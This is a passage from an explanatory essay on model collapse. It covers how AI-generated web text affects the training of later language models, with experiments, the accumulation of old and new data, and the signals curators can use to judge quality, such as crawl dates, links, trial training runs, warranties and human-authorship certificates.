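where *n* is the size of the sample. With *n* = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. With *n* = 10,000, 99% would be left. The centre also drifts, because each round starts from the previous round's slightly wrong estimate. After 100 rounds with *n* = 100, it has typically moved by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

The 37% is an average over many runs of the experiment. A typical run keeps only about 13% of the variance, but a few keep much more and pull the average up. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used a corrected variance estimate that does not shrink on average, and proved that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. With their estimate, a typical run keeps about 36% of the variance after 100 rounds, even though the average stays at 100%. *Context Collapse*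 (2026) argues that what happens in almost every run is more informative than the average.

Rare cases disappear first. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the centre does not move, values more than three of the original standard deviations from the centre go from about one in 370 to fewer than one in a million. Topics in text can disappear in a similar way. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 pages and reproduces their mix of topics exactly. A topic that normally appears on one page in 100 has only a 0.004% chance of being absent from those pages, while one that normally appears on one page in 1,000 has a 37% chance. If a topic is absent, the model never writes about it, and neither does any later model that learns only from this one's output. If each new model learns only from the previous one's output, a single topic eventually remains, and each topic's chance of being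 the one left equals its original share.

Shumailov and colleagues describe two further sources of error in real models. A model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to numbers that form two separate humps. The training procedure may also have biases. Both can make a model produce things that never occur in the original data, so a chain of models can gain errors as well as lose rare cases.

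### The ninth generation of a small model

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They trained the pretrained model further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They used the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original, to train the next model. They repeated this up to a ninth generation and ran each experiment five times.

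Training on the real articles cut the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 115 to 34 (lower perplexity means better predictions). Later generations did worse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier version of the experiment and reports that perplexity rose, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly.

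The published samples look worse than one would expect from those numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph on church architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, but also more text that it would never have produced. Repetition did not explain the decline, because penalising repeated phrases doubled the perplexity.

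The experiment is a poor guide to what will happen with web text. OPT-125m is tiny, and the team generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so reduces variety even before any retraining. More importantly, the main version of the experiment discarded all the human text after the first round, while curators still have their old crawls.

### When the old text stays

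*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when AI-generated text is added to the existing training data instead of replacing it. The team trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new dataset of the same size. When this replaced the previous dataset, the error on test stories rose each round in every model. When the team kept all the earlier data, the error stayed the same or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment's "real" data also came from AI.

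Having more data does not explain the difference. The team also replaced the old stories with AI-generated datasets that grew as fast as the accumulated data, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. Even with accumulation, the error of a model that generates pictures of faces rose slowly, and the model seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

A regression model explains why the error can stay bounded. Suppose that each model has to estimate an unknown relationship, *w*, from a batch of noisy examples. The noise in the first batch causes an error, *e*₁, so the first estimate is *w* + *e*₁. That model then produces the answers for a second batch, with fresh noise. A model fitted to the second batch alone would arrive at *w* + *e*₁ + *e*₂. If each batch replaces the last, the estimate after *n* rounds is

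*w* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *eₙ*

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. If each round's batch causes an expected squared error of *s*², the total after *n* rounds is *n* × *s*².

Now suppose that all the old batches stay. In round *i* there are *i* batches of equal size, and all use the same inputs, so the new estimate is the average of what each batch would give alone. The earlier *i* − 1 batches together give the previous estimate. The new batch gives the previous estimate plus *eᵢ*. Averaging them adds only *eᵢ*/*i* to the previous estimate, so after *n* rounds it is

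*w* + *e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/3 + … + *eₙ*/*n*

and the expected squared error is

*s*² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. For AI-generated datasets that grow without any human text, the corresponding sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which rises slowly but has no limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of *s*². Its last column is for comparison and assumes that people supply every batch:

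| Rounds | New batch replaces old | Growing, all AI | Old batches stay | All human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

After 100 rounds of accumulation, the amount of human data is the same as at the start, but it makes up only 1% of the total. Even so, the error has hardly changed since round 10. Some researchers do consider the human share critical. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), for example, cites a proof that stability depends on a high enough ratio of real data. Responding to a similar result, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a minimum share is sufficient to avoid a runaway error but not necessary.

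Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but the model still loses accuracy. In the table, the error with accumulation is 1.63, compared with 1 for a curator who ignored every AI batch and 0.01 for one with 100 human batches. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) objects that accumulation can add so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained on real data alone. Accumulation preserves what the model learned from the first batch, but it can't supply what more human batches would have taught it.

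### Limited budgets and worse text

The accumulation experiments also assume that the training budget grows with the data, so the model in round 100 trains on 100 times as much as the first. A curator with a fixed budget has to train on a selection of the data, and the human share of that selection falls as AI text accumulates. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the average error appears to level off in this case too, but when they wrote, nobody had proved that it must.

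Rare knowledge is more at risk. Suppose a fact appears on one human page in 10,000 and on no AI page, and a curator picks a million pages at random. If all the pages in the pool are human, the selection contains the fact about 100 times. If AI pages are added until only a quarter of the pool is human, the selection contains it about 25 times, and if only 1% is human, about once, even though the fact is still on as many web pages as before.

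AI text on the web may also be worse than the text in the experiments, where each new batch was sampled at random from the latest model. Publishers of filler may use an old or cheap model and repeat its mistakes year after year. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that in regression, if even 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving the model. Larger models can make this worse, although extremely large ones may reduce the problem without removing it.

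That result need not be as alarming as it sounds. Suppose the right answer to some question is 0, human text gives this answer on average, and a fixed AI source gives 1. A model that averages a mixture with 1% AI text will settle on 0.01, and more of the same mixture won't bring it closer to 0. This is what Dohmatob and colleagues mean by collapse, but an error of 0.01 may be too small to notice. The size of the error depends on how wrong the AI text is and what share of the data it makes up.

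*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that such a floor also exists under stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train most neural networks, and that a two-stage procedure avoids the floor. A curator would presumably have to know which data were synthetic to use this procedure.

The source of a text may matter more than whether AI wrote it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other. A model can train on synthetic data alone without collapsing, as long as its source draws on stable data, but it collapses if its data comes from unstable sources, such as models with no link to stable data. A curator usually can't tell which kind of model wrote a scraped page.

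### Eight meanings of model collapse

Researchers who disagree about model collapse often mean different things by it. Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers and found eight definitions, which fall into three groups:

| What gets worse | Definitions of collapse |
|---|---|
| Average error on real data | A catastrophic rise; any rise at all; a rise without limit |
| The output itself | Variance falls towards zero; whole categories vanish or blur together; rare cases vanish; the model produces things that do not occur in real data |
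| The benefit of more data | Error no longer falls with the size of the training set as it does with real data |

Two teams disagreed about whether the same chart showed collapse. An image generator's error score had doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the score had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the score had stopped rising.

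The bell-curve proof by Shumailov and colleagues covers two distinct effects. The variance shrinks to zero, and the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the growing distance comes entirely from the drift of the curve's centre, not from the shrinking variance.

They also estimate how long collapse would take. If a model copies the frequencies in its data exactly, the expected number of rounds until only one outcome is left is proportional to the number of data points multiplied by the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing anything. This is reassuring only about total collapse, because a word or fact that occurs just once can disappear in the first round.

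Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error, because people who curate training data in practice keep old text, add new text and improve their filters. They do expect models to lose some rare cases, although they can't say how many or how quickly. Their forecast depends on their judgement of which experiments are realistic, but the distinction between average error and rare cases is useful even to readers who disagree with that judgement.

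### New human text in every round

People keep writing, so a realistic analysis should add new human text as well as AI text. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study this case. In each round, people and the current model both add new text, and the next model trains on everything so far. A fraction α of each new batch is human, and nobody has to identify which text that is.

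A simplified version of their argument goes as follows. Let *D* be the distance between the accumulated text and purely human text, and suppose that the model reproduces the accumulated text perfectly. The AI part of a new batch is then also at distance *D*, so the batch as a whole is at distance (1 − α)*D*. In round *i* it makes up 1/*i* of the data. Adding it multiplies the distance by

1 − α/*i*

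and over *t* rounds these factors shrink the distance roughly in proportion to *t*^(−α).

Real models also need time to learn from clean data. If a model's error on purely human text falls as *t*^(−*p*), then Wang and colleagues prove that with AI text mixed in, it falls at least as fast as

*t*^(−min(*p*, α))

apart from a logarithmic factor when *p* and α are equal. A model that learns slowly anyway therefore loses little from contamination.

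For example, let *p* be 0.5. If three-quarters of each new batch is human, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds, the same as with clean text. If a quarter is human, it takes 16 times as many rounds, and if a tenth is human, about 1,000 times as many. The error still goes to zero, but in the last case it falls too slowly to be useful in practice.

In this model, it matters whether people keep publishing where curators can reach their work. The relevant figure is the human share of new text, not of the whole crawl. Graphite's estimate that AI writes about half of new English articles would put α near 0.5 for those articles. But nobody knows *p* for a large language model trained on the web. The theory also does not cover text from older models or other companies' models, which makes up much of the AI text there.

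The human text has to be right, too. Wang and colleagues show that if it has a fixed bias, the models converge on the biased version, but they can still recover if the bias in new human text fades over time.

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies the worst case through a game. An opponent secretly chooses a language and reveals valid sentences from it, one at a time. From some point on, the player must produce only new, valid sentences. In the paper's version, the opponent may also slip in the player's own earlier sentences, including invalid ones.

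The player can defend against replays by ignoring any sentence that matches something it has already produced. This can fail on its own, because the opponent can repeat valid sentences that the player happened to guess, and the player then learns nothing from them. Racca and colleagues solve this by restricting what the player may produce at the start. With this restriction, the player can do as well as it would without replays, provided that a fixed number of examples is enough for every possible language. When the number may depend on the language, replays can make it impossible to win a game that the player would otherwise be able to win.

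Racca and colleagues point out that the defences that work in the game resemble data cleaning and watermarking. Web publishers are not trying to defeat a model, so the impossible cases may never arise. But the game leaves out the problem that a real developer can keep a record of its own model's output but not of everyone else's.

### FineWeb's test of 96 crawls

In 2024, Hugging Face tested real web text by training two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each of the 96 crawls in FineWeb, each model on a different random sample of 27 billion tokens. It averaged the two models' test scores across three versions saved near the end of each training run. Some crawls produced much worse models than others, and the most recent few produced good ones.

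Hugging Face wondered whether AI text had helped the models trained on it. The team counted words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until early 2023, then rose steeply. The team concluded that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even have improved the models.

The test cannot show what caused the high scores, because the crawls differ in many other ways. The team looked at changes in the most common web addresses and at possible leaks of test questions, but could not explain why older crawls varied so much. If other changes had raised the scores by two points and AI text had lowered them by one, the newest crawls would still have scored higher. The phrases are also a crude measure of AI text, since people use them too and much AI text contains none.

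The crawls also contained little AI text. The newest dates from April 2024, when Visokay and colleagues' estimates suggest that AI text was probably on about 8% of crawled pages, a third of the share in August 2026. Each model learned from a single crawl, so the test doesn't measure what happens over several generations of models. The test used far less text than a leading model needs, and Hugging Face warns that the result may not hold for much larger training runs.

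A better test would take a 2026 crawl, replace the AI-written pages with human ones of similar length and topic, and train models on both versions. Hugging Face used a little over 60,000 hours on high-end chips to train its 192 models, about 310 hours each. Sorting the AI-written pages from the human ones could be the expensive part. At roughly 1,000 tokens a page, 27 billion tokens is about 27 million pages. Checking them would cost about $5,400 with Binoculars, which misses much of the newest AI text, and about $1.9 million with Pangram's commercial detector at the price He and Govindan paid.

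### Text that curators commission

The evidence is much better for synthetic data that developers make on purpose. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. The team used a language model to rewrite low-quality web pages in the style of Wikipedia and to turn high-quality pages into several kinds of text, including summaries, lists of facts and pairs of questions and answers. In *Recycling the Web*, Meta and its research partners had a larger model work out the purpose of each page and write a better version, then kept the top 10% of the results. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* tested several formats and found that tables, maths problems, FAQs and tutorials worked best.

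All three improved average test scores:

| Synthetic text | Size of the trained model | Test | Filtered web text alone | With synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 8 billion parameters | MMLU | 53.4 | 59.0 |
| Improved versions of web pages | 7 billion | Average of 22 tasks | 42.0 | 44.5 |
| Tables | 1.2 billion | Average of 12 tests | 13.8 | 17.2 |

The rows are not comparable because the tests and amounts of training differ. Su and colleagues also chose their web pages differently, so the gain in the first row does not come from synthetic text alone. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so training on questions and answers may also help a model with the format.

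The second row is a cleaner comparison. Its mixture is half original and half rewritten text from the same pool of pages, and about 82% of the rewritten text comes from pages the filter would have discarded. The gain grew with model size, from 1.0 points at 1 billion parameters to 1.3 at 3 billion and 2.5 at 7 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the mixture also beat filtered web text from a pool twice as large, which scored 42.5.

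Human text was still necessary for the best results. In *Recycling the Web*, models with 3 billion parameters scored 31.7 when trained on rewritten text alone and 36.2 on the best original text. Hugging Face and its co-authors found that all four of their synthetic formats worked better mixed with web text than alone. Tutorials, for example, scored 12.3 alone and 14.3 in an equal mixture. When they varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, results peaked between 60% and 80%. A mostly AI-written corpus can therefore produce a better model than web text alone, if the AI text is of the right kind.

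The effect of AI-written text on a model depends largely on where the text's information comes from. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found no decline in performance after one round of training on rephrased web text mixed with natural text. Textbook-style text generated from scratch often made models worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. A rephrased page retains some of what its original writer knew, while text generated from scratch can only draw on what the model already contains.

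The rewriting teams also controlled and checked each step. Su and colleagues, for example, split long pages into segments because the model oversimplified long texts. They deleted incomplete or very short results and removed stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version". They also knew which text was synthetic, so they could test each kind separately and decide how much to use.

Nobody does this for the two hundred articles on roof leaks. The site owner may have given the model no source and checked nothing, and the curator doesn't know which model wrote the articles or how many other sites carry similar ones. Some scraped AI text will be as good as commissioned text. For example, a company that has a model turn an engineer's notes into a manual adds knowledge that no model had. But the gains from commissioned text are weak evidence about the average AI-written page in a crawl.

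More complete synthetic text does not always train better models. Hugging Face and its collaborators compared maths problems written by two small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. All of Qwen's outputs in a sample of 1,000 had a clearly marked problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's problems had higher average test scores. The team attributes this to variety, because 115 of Qwen's outputs began with identical text, while the most common opening in SmolLM2's appeared only three times.

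### What progress at the leading companies shows

The leading models have kept improving through 2026, while the share of crawled pages with AI text has risen to about 24%. This contradicts the popular prediction that AI text on the web would soon make new models useless.

Improvement in newer models does not show that scraped AI text is harmless, because companies also use more computing power and better training methods with each generation, which can hide a loss from worse data. The companies do not publish how much scraped AI text they remove, how much text from before ChatGPT they keep, or how much synthetic data they add. A model trained on the same budget without scraped AI text might have been better still, and only the companies could run that comparison at full scale.

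Schaeffer and colleagues argue that leading developers have already collected large amounts of text from before the AI boom, so they don't need to take special steps to preserve it. If so, their models are unlikely to collapse outright, for the reason given in the regression example. A new company can still get old web text from Common Crawl, but not what Common Crawl missed. Every company depends on newer text to cover events, products and research since 2023.

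### What average scores miss

A model's average score can rise while it loses rare knowledge. Suppose a test has 990 questions on common subjects and 10 on rare ones. One model answers 792 of the common questions and 6 of the rare ones correctly, for a total of 798. Its successor answers 802 common questions and 1 rare one correctly, for a total of 803. Curators who choose their data by average scores would prefer the successor's training data, even though the successor has lost most of the earlier model's knowledge of rare subjects. This weakens the advantage that testing gives curators over Akerlof's car buyers.

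*SynthSentry* (2026) cites research in which repeated training on AI text removes the rare end of the distribution rather than thinning all of it evenly. It also describes fluency and factual accuracy diverging in language models trained this way. Such a model may still write fluently about an unusual kind of roof tile after losing the facts about it, so fluent writing is no evidence that rare knowledge has survived.

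A model's output can lose variety without losing accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Briesch and colleagues in which each generation of a language model trained on AI text along with new real data. The output stayed largely coherent but became less diverse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) treats the narrowing of ideas as a danger in its own right and, as its title indicates, presents diversity among models as a protection. That protection would be weaker if most publishers used the same few chatbots.

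Models can also inherit errors. Suppose an AI article recommends the wrong sealant for a leaking roof, and 50 other sites publish reworded versions of it. If deduplication misses the reworded copies, the next model learns the mistake from what look like 51 independent sources. Collecting more text doesn't help if the same share of it repeats the mistake. Correcting it would take new pages from people who have repaired roofs, on sites that crawlers can still reach.

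## How curators can keep a sign of quality

A curator looking for such pages needs a sign that sets them apart from filler. By Spence's condition, that sign must be harder for a producer of filler to provide than for a careful writer. Fluent prose no longer meets this condition. Detectors and watermarks rely on traces of AI in the words, and a publisher can often avoid both by switching to another model. Other signs lie outside the text, such as when a crawler saved a page or which sites link to it. Their value depends on how easily a producer of filler could imitate them.

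### The date of the crawl

Nobody can add a page to a 2019 crawl today, so producers of filler cannot fake its date. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of crawled pages with AI text grew by only 0.2 percentage points a year between January 2019 and February 2023. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, compare text from before 2022 to steel from before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Makers of some nuclear and medical sensors need that steel because later steel contains traces of fallout.

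The date has to come from the crawler, because a site owner can put "2019" above an article that a chatbot wrote this morning. An old headline doesn't prove that the text is old either. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) describes a reporter who seems to have republished AI-assisted versions of old stories in 2025, including one from 2021. A curator should therefore use the text stored in the old crawl, not whatever is at the same address now.

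Common Crawl's text from before 2023 comes to 240 trillion tokens in the DCLM-Pool dataset, but Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) note in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that a strictly filtered version has only about 3.8 trillion. By a common rule of thumb, that is too little for a model with a trillion parameters, even if the curator repeats the text.

Earlier research that Mohri and colleagues cite found that repeating data has diminishing returns after about four passes. The best number of passes also depends on the model's size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), 36 repeats of a Wikipedia-derived dataset worked better than 24 for a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 worked better for one with 80 million. Both models are tiny, but the result suggests that a curator who chooses the number by testing a small model may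 repeat an archive too often when training a larger one. Repeating an archive from before 2024 also can't teach a model about a sealant that came onto the market that year.

### Links and well-known names

For newer pages, a curator can look at who links to them, since AI text is less than half as common on the best-linked domains as on the least-linked ones. Links from a producer's own obscure sites add little to a domain's PageRank. Links from established sites are harder to get, though some producers buy them or buy an old domain that already has them.

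The larger problem is that a strict rule based on links would discard mostly human writing, including much that well-linked sites don't cover. The best-linked tier holds only 2.7% of the pages that Visokay and colleagues counted in the latest crawl. Most of the rest are in the two lowest tiers, on sites such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor. Even in the lowest tier, more than 70% of pages contain no AI text.

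A familiar name is another possible sign, and newspapers are a good test because they have reputations to lose. Russell and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing:

| Articles | AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| All newspapers | 9.1% |
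| Circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |
| Three leading newspapers, news | 0.7% |
| Three leading newspapers, opinion | 4.6% |

The three newspapers are *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*. Detector errors cannot explain the figure for their opinion pages, since Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022. Many of the flagged pieces came from guests such as politicians and executives, while veteran columnists used almost no AI. A newspaper's name is therefore a better guide to its own reporters' work than to its guests' work.

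A newspaper's size is also a rough guide to its AI use. When every newspaper counts equally, however many articles it published, the gap narrows to 5.0% at large papers against 8.5% at small ones. The circulation figures date mostly from 2019 and cover only about half of the newspapers. AI use also varies by owner, exceeding 15% at two newspaper groups and staying below 1% at two others.

An article's origin is also related to its quality. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one made-up claim in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. The errors included invented quotations and wrong statistics.

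A brand name protects buyers only if they notice when quality falls, and newspaper readers often cannot tell whether they are reading AI text. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only seven disclosed the use of AI. Two of those newspapers had policies against it. A newspaper that switches to AI without disclosing it may therefore keep its reputation for years, so a curator has to check recent articles instead of relying on an old list of trusted sites. Even then, the large newspapers with the least AI text are among the sites most likely to block crawlers.

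### A test drive for text

Curators can judge text by training small models with and without it and comparing the results. This trial training is the closest they come to a car buyer's test drive. For most of its trials, Hugging Face used models with 1.82 billion parameters and about 28 billion tokens of text. The team used tests that give clear results even for small models, and confirmed its main choices with longer runs on 350 billion tokens.

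A short training run takes about 310 hours on a high-end chip, and a long one would take about 4,000 at the same rate. Hugging Face tested 17 candidate filters this way and chose three. That much computation is reasonable for a filter that the team will apply to trillions of tokens, but far too much for judging single pages or small sites.

A producer of filler cannot easily fake a good result, because the text has to improve a model. Cheap AI text that does so is not a lemon for the curator. But a batch can get a good result even if some of it is filler. Suppose a batch of human pages raises a model's score by 5 points, and replacing a tenth of it with useless filler lowers the gain to 4.5. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found that scores can vary between runs on the same data with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. With that much variation, a curator would need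 about 128 runs on each version to detect the half-point loss reliably.

*DataDecide* also measures how often small trials lead to the right choice. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on 25 corpora and compared the rankings of the corpora at smaller sizes with the ranking at 1 billion parameters. For any two corpora, the ranking at 150 million parameters matched the ranking at 1 billion about 80% of the time. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 pairs were ranked in the wrong order.

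Small models predicted scores on science questions well, but predicted scores on a test of social reasoning poorly at every size. Predictions improved when they used the probability a small model gave to the right answer, instead of only whether it chose that answer. Trials using 0.01% of the full run's computing power then led to the correct choice over 80% of the time on five benchmarks, including two for computer code.

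Trials can also be too small to be reliable. In *Olmix* (2026), models with at least 15 million parameters ranked data mixtures much as 1-billion-parameter models did, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 or more, where 1 means identical rankings. For 1-million-parameter models, the correlation was 0.73. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that very small trials tend to be inaccurate for mathematics and code because the models have not trained enough to do either.

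Even the settings of a trial can decide the winner. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a well-known dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. A slight increase in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, reversed the result. They explain this with an approximation for a single step, which lowers the error on test text by about

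*ηa* − *η*²*b*/2

where *η* is the learning rate, *a* measures how well the dataset pushes the model in a useful direction, and *b* measures the harm from stepping too far. Suppose *a* is 3 and *b* is 20 for one dataset, and *a* is 2 and *b* is 4 for another. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first dataset is better, with a gain of 0.029 against 0.020. At 0.2 the second is better, with 0.32 against 0.20.

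Teams that train large models tune the learning rate to the data, so a small-model trial at one fixed rate can reject the dataset that would have produced the best large model after tuning. Wang and colleagues recommend using a very low rate for trials. Across 23 datasets, this raised the correlation between the dataset rankings from a small model and from a tuned model with 1 billion parameters to more than 0.95.

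Short trials also miss problems that appear only in the full dataset, because they use so little text. A sample of 28 billion tokens is about 0.2% of FineWeb. If 51 articles recommend the wrong sealant, the sample will probably contain none of them, but a model trained on the whole dataset would be trained on all 51. Hugging Face had the same difficulty with duplicates. When it simulated a dataset in which every page occurs 100 times, a sample of a billion tokens contained almost no repeats.

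A short trial can also lead curators to reject text that a larger model could use. Mohri and colleagues took a random 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little computing power, but the best with models of at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Adding pages whose words the team had shuffled at random even improved some of the larger models.

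If this holds at full scale, curators may eventually have little reason to filter. Mohri and colleagues predict that the unfiltered 240 trillion tokens could become the better choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, but this extrapolates far beyond their experiments. Their data also predates chatbots. They warn that false content that looks just like high-quality text could do harm, but say they did not find much of it in Common Crawl. The two hundred articles on leaks may be that kind of content, and newer crawls contain far more pages like them.

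### Paid writers who use chatbots

A curator who needs new human text can pay people to write it. Akerlof's model fits this case much better than it fits scraping, because the text has a price and the writer knows how it was produced. If generated pages pass for human work, they can lower the price until honest writers leave.

In ChatGPT's first year, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a detector for this task and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The lower figure counts only summaries the detector rated at least 98% likely to be AI-written, and the higher one counts those rated above 50%. This well-known estimate rests on 46 summaries by 44 people,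 and chatbots are unusually good at this task.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) later ran a larger experiment on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they estimated that 27.6% of workers used AI when nothing discouraged them. The figure fell to 15.9% when the instructions asked workers not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image, which made copying harder. Of the 31 workers whom strict checks identified as AI users, only 11 admitted it.

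The AI summaries in that experiment kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, but were much more similar to each other. A buyer who checks one summary at a time might prefer the AI versions and end up with a uniform collection.

More recent figures vary widely. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used AI for open-ended questions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded keystrokes and pasting. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. A polite request not to use AI reduced suspected use to zero on Prolific. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but also made the answers worse.

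These are estimates, since nobody knows for certain who used AI. But on both platforms, Xu and Malkin admitted only people whose customers had approved more than 98% of their previous work. A high rating on Mechanical Turk was therefore no sign of human work, perhaps because AI answers had also received good ratings.

AI companies have the same problem with their own contractors. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several people hired to supply human judgement for OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, which hires such contractors, forbids this in their contracts. Internal instructions tell reviewers to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue" and not to use AI detectors, which the instructions call unreliable. Signs include repetitive wording and work finished suspiciously fast.

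Cox gives no figure for how common this is. Human work can also be poor. One contractor who has worked for various AI companies admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. These studies show that the quality of paid writing can be hidden from buyers, but none measured whether falling pay drove honest workers out, as Akerlof predicted.

### Warranties, audits and certificates

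Buying an existing archive is safer, because the curator knows the publisher and can compare older articles with dated crawls. For newer articles, the publisher could give a warranty that people wrote them, like the guarantees in Akerlof's paper. But publishers can only promise what they know. Terms.Law's *AI and Data Licensing*, a lawyer's memo, describes the same problem with promising that nobody whose data is in the collection has opted out of the use. Most sellers can't be sure of this, so the memo qualifies the promise with "to its knowledge". A newspaper that doesn't ask its guest writers whether they used AI could hardly promise more about authorship.

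Under the memo, the seller also covers the cost of claims that the text infringes someone else's rights. That protects the buyer from lawsuits but provides no compensation if the text is filler. A warranty of human authorship would need its own penalty, a limit on AI editing, and a way to check compliance.

Checking is much cheaper here than in a crawl. Suppose a publisher sells 10,000 recent articles and AI wrote 10% of them. The buyer runs Pangram's commercial detector on 30, and the detector misses 13% of AI texts. The chance that it flags at least one AI article is

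1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.87)³⁰ ≈ 93%

and the check costs about $2. If AI wrote only 1%, the buyer would need to check about 300 articles for the same chance, at a cost of $21. The warranty then makes the audit worth more, because one bad sample can lead to a refund for the whole archive. On the open web, a curator who finds filler has nobody to send the bill to.

Authors can also sell licenses themselves, through a marketplace described in Authors Guild's *Created by Humans AI Licensing FAQ*. They claim their books, choose whether to license them for training, reference or both, and can restrict uses such as verbatim quotation. If a publisher licenses the book instead, the author may not see any money at first, in which case the payment does little to keep them writing. According to Authors Guild's *AI Model Clauses*, such income usually goes towards repaying the author's advance unless the contract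 specifies otherwise.

Scraping also weakens sellers' position. TollBit, a bot-tracking company, estimates that AI bots ignored robots.txt in 30% of their page requests in late 2025, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. A developer that can scrape an article for free has less reason to pay for it, and a publisher that needs licence income may spend less on reporting.

Certificates are meant to help readers, but curators could use them too. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* lets authors certify that a person wrote the text of their book, and The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* is similar. In the newsletter *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), one of the Canadian organisers writes that one of the first questions was how they would verify honest use. Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI world*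 describes certification that involves publishers as well as authors.

If a certificate rests only on the author's word, a dishonest author can get it as easily as an honest one. It meets Spence's condition only if lying is risky. An established novelist who lies risks a career, and the Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* says that publishers have cancelled several books over suspected AI text. Someone who publishes fifty books under invented names risks very little. The same guidance warns that honest authors fear false accusations by imperfect detectors, so a stricter scheme would also have to look at drafts or notes.

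### A right of access to old text

Text from before 2022 gives an advantage to the companies that already hold it. Burden and colleagues, a group of lawyers and AI researchers, argue that the law should let newcomers use it. Anyone can download old web pages from Common Crawl, but a newcomer cannot now buy or collect anything like the huge amounts of private text from before chatbots held by companies that run email, messaging or grammar-checking services.

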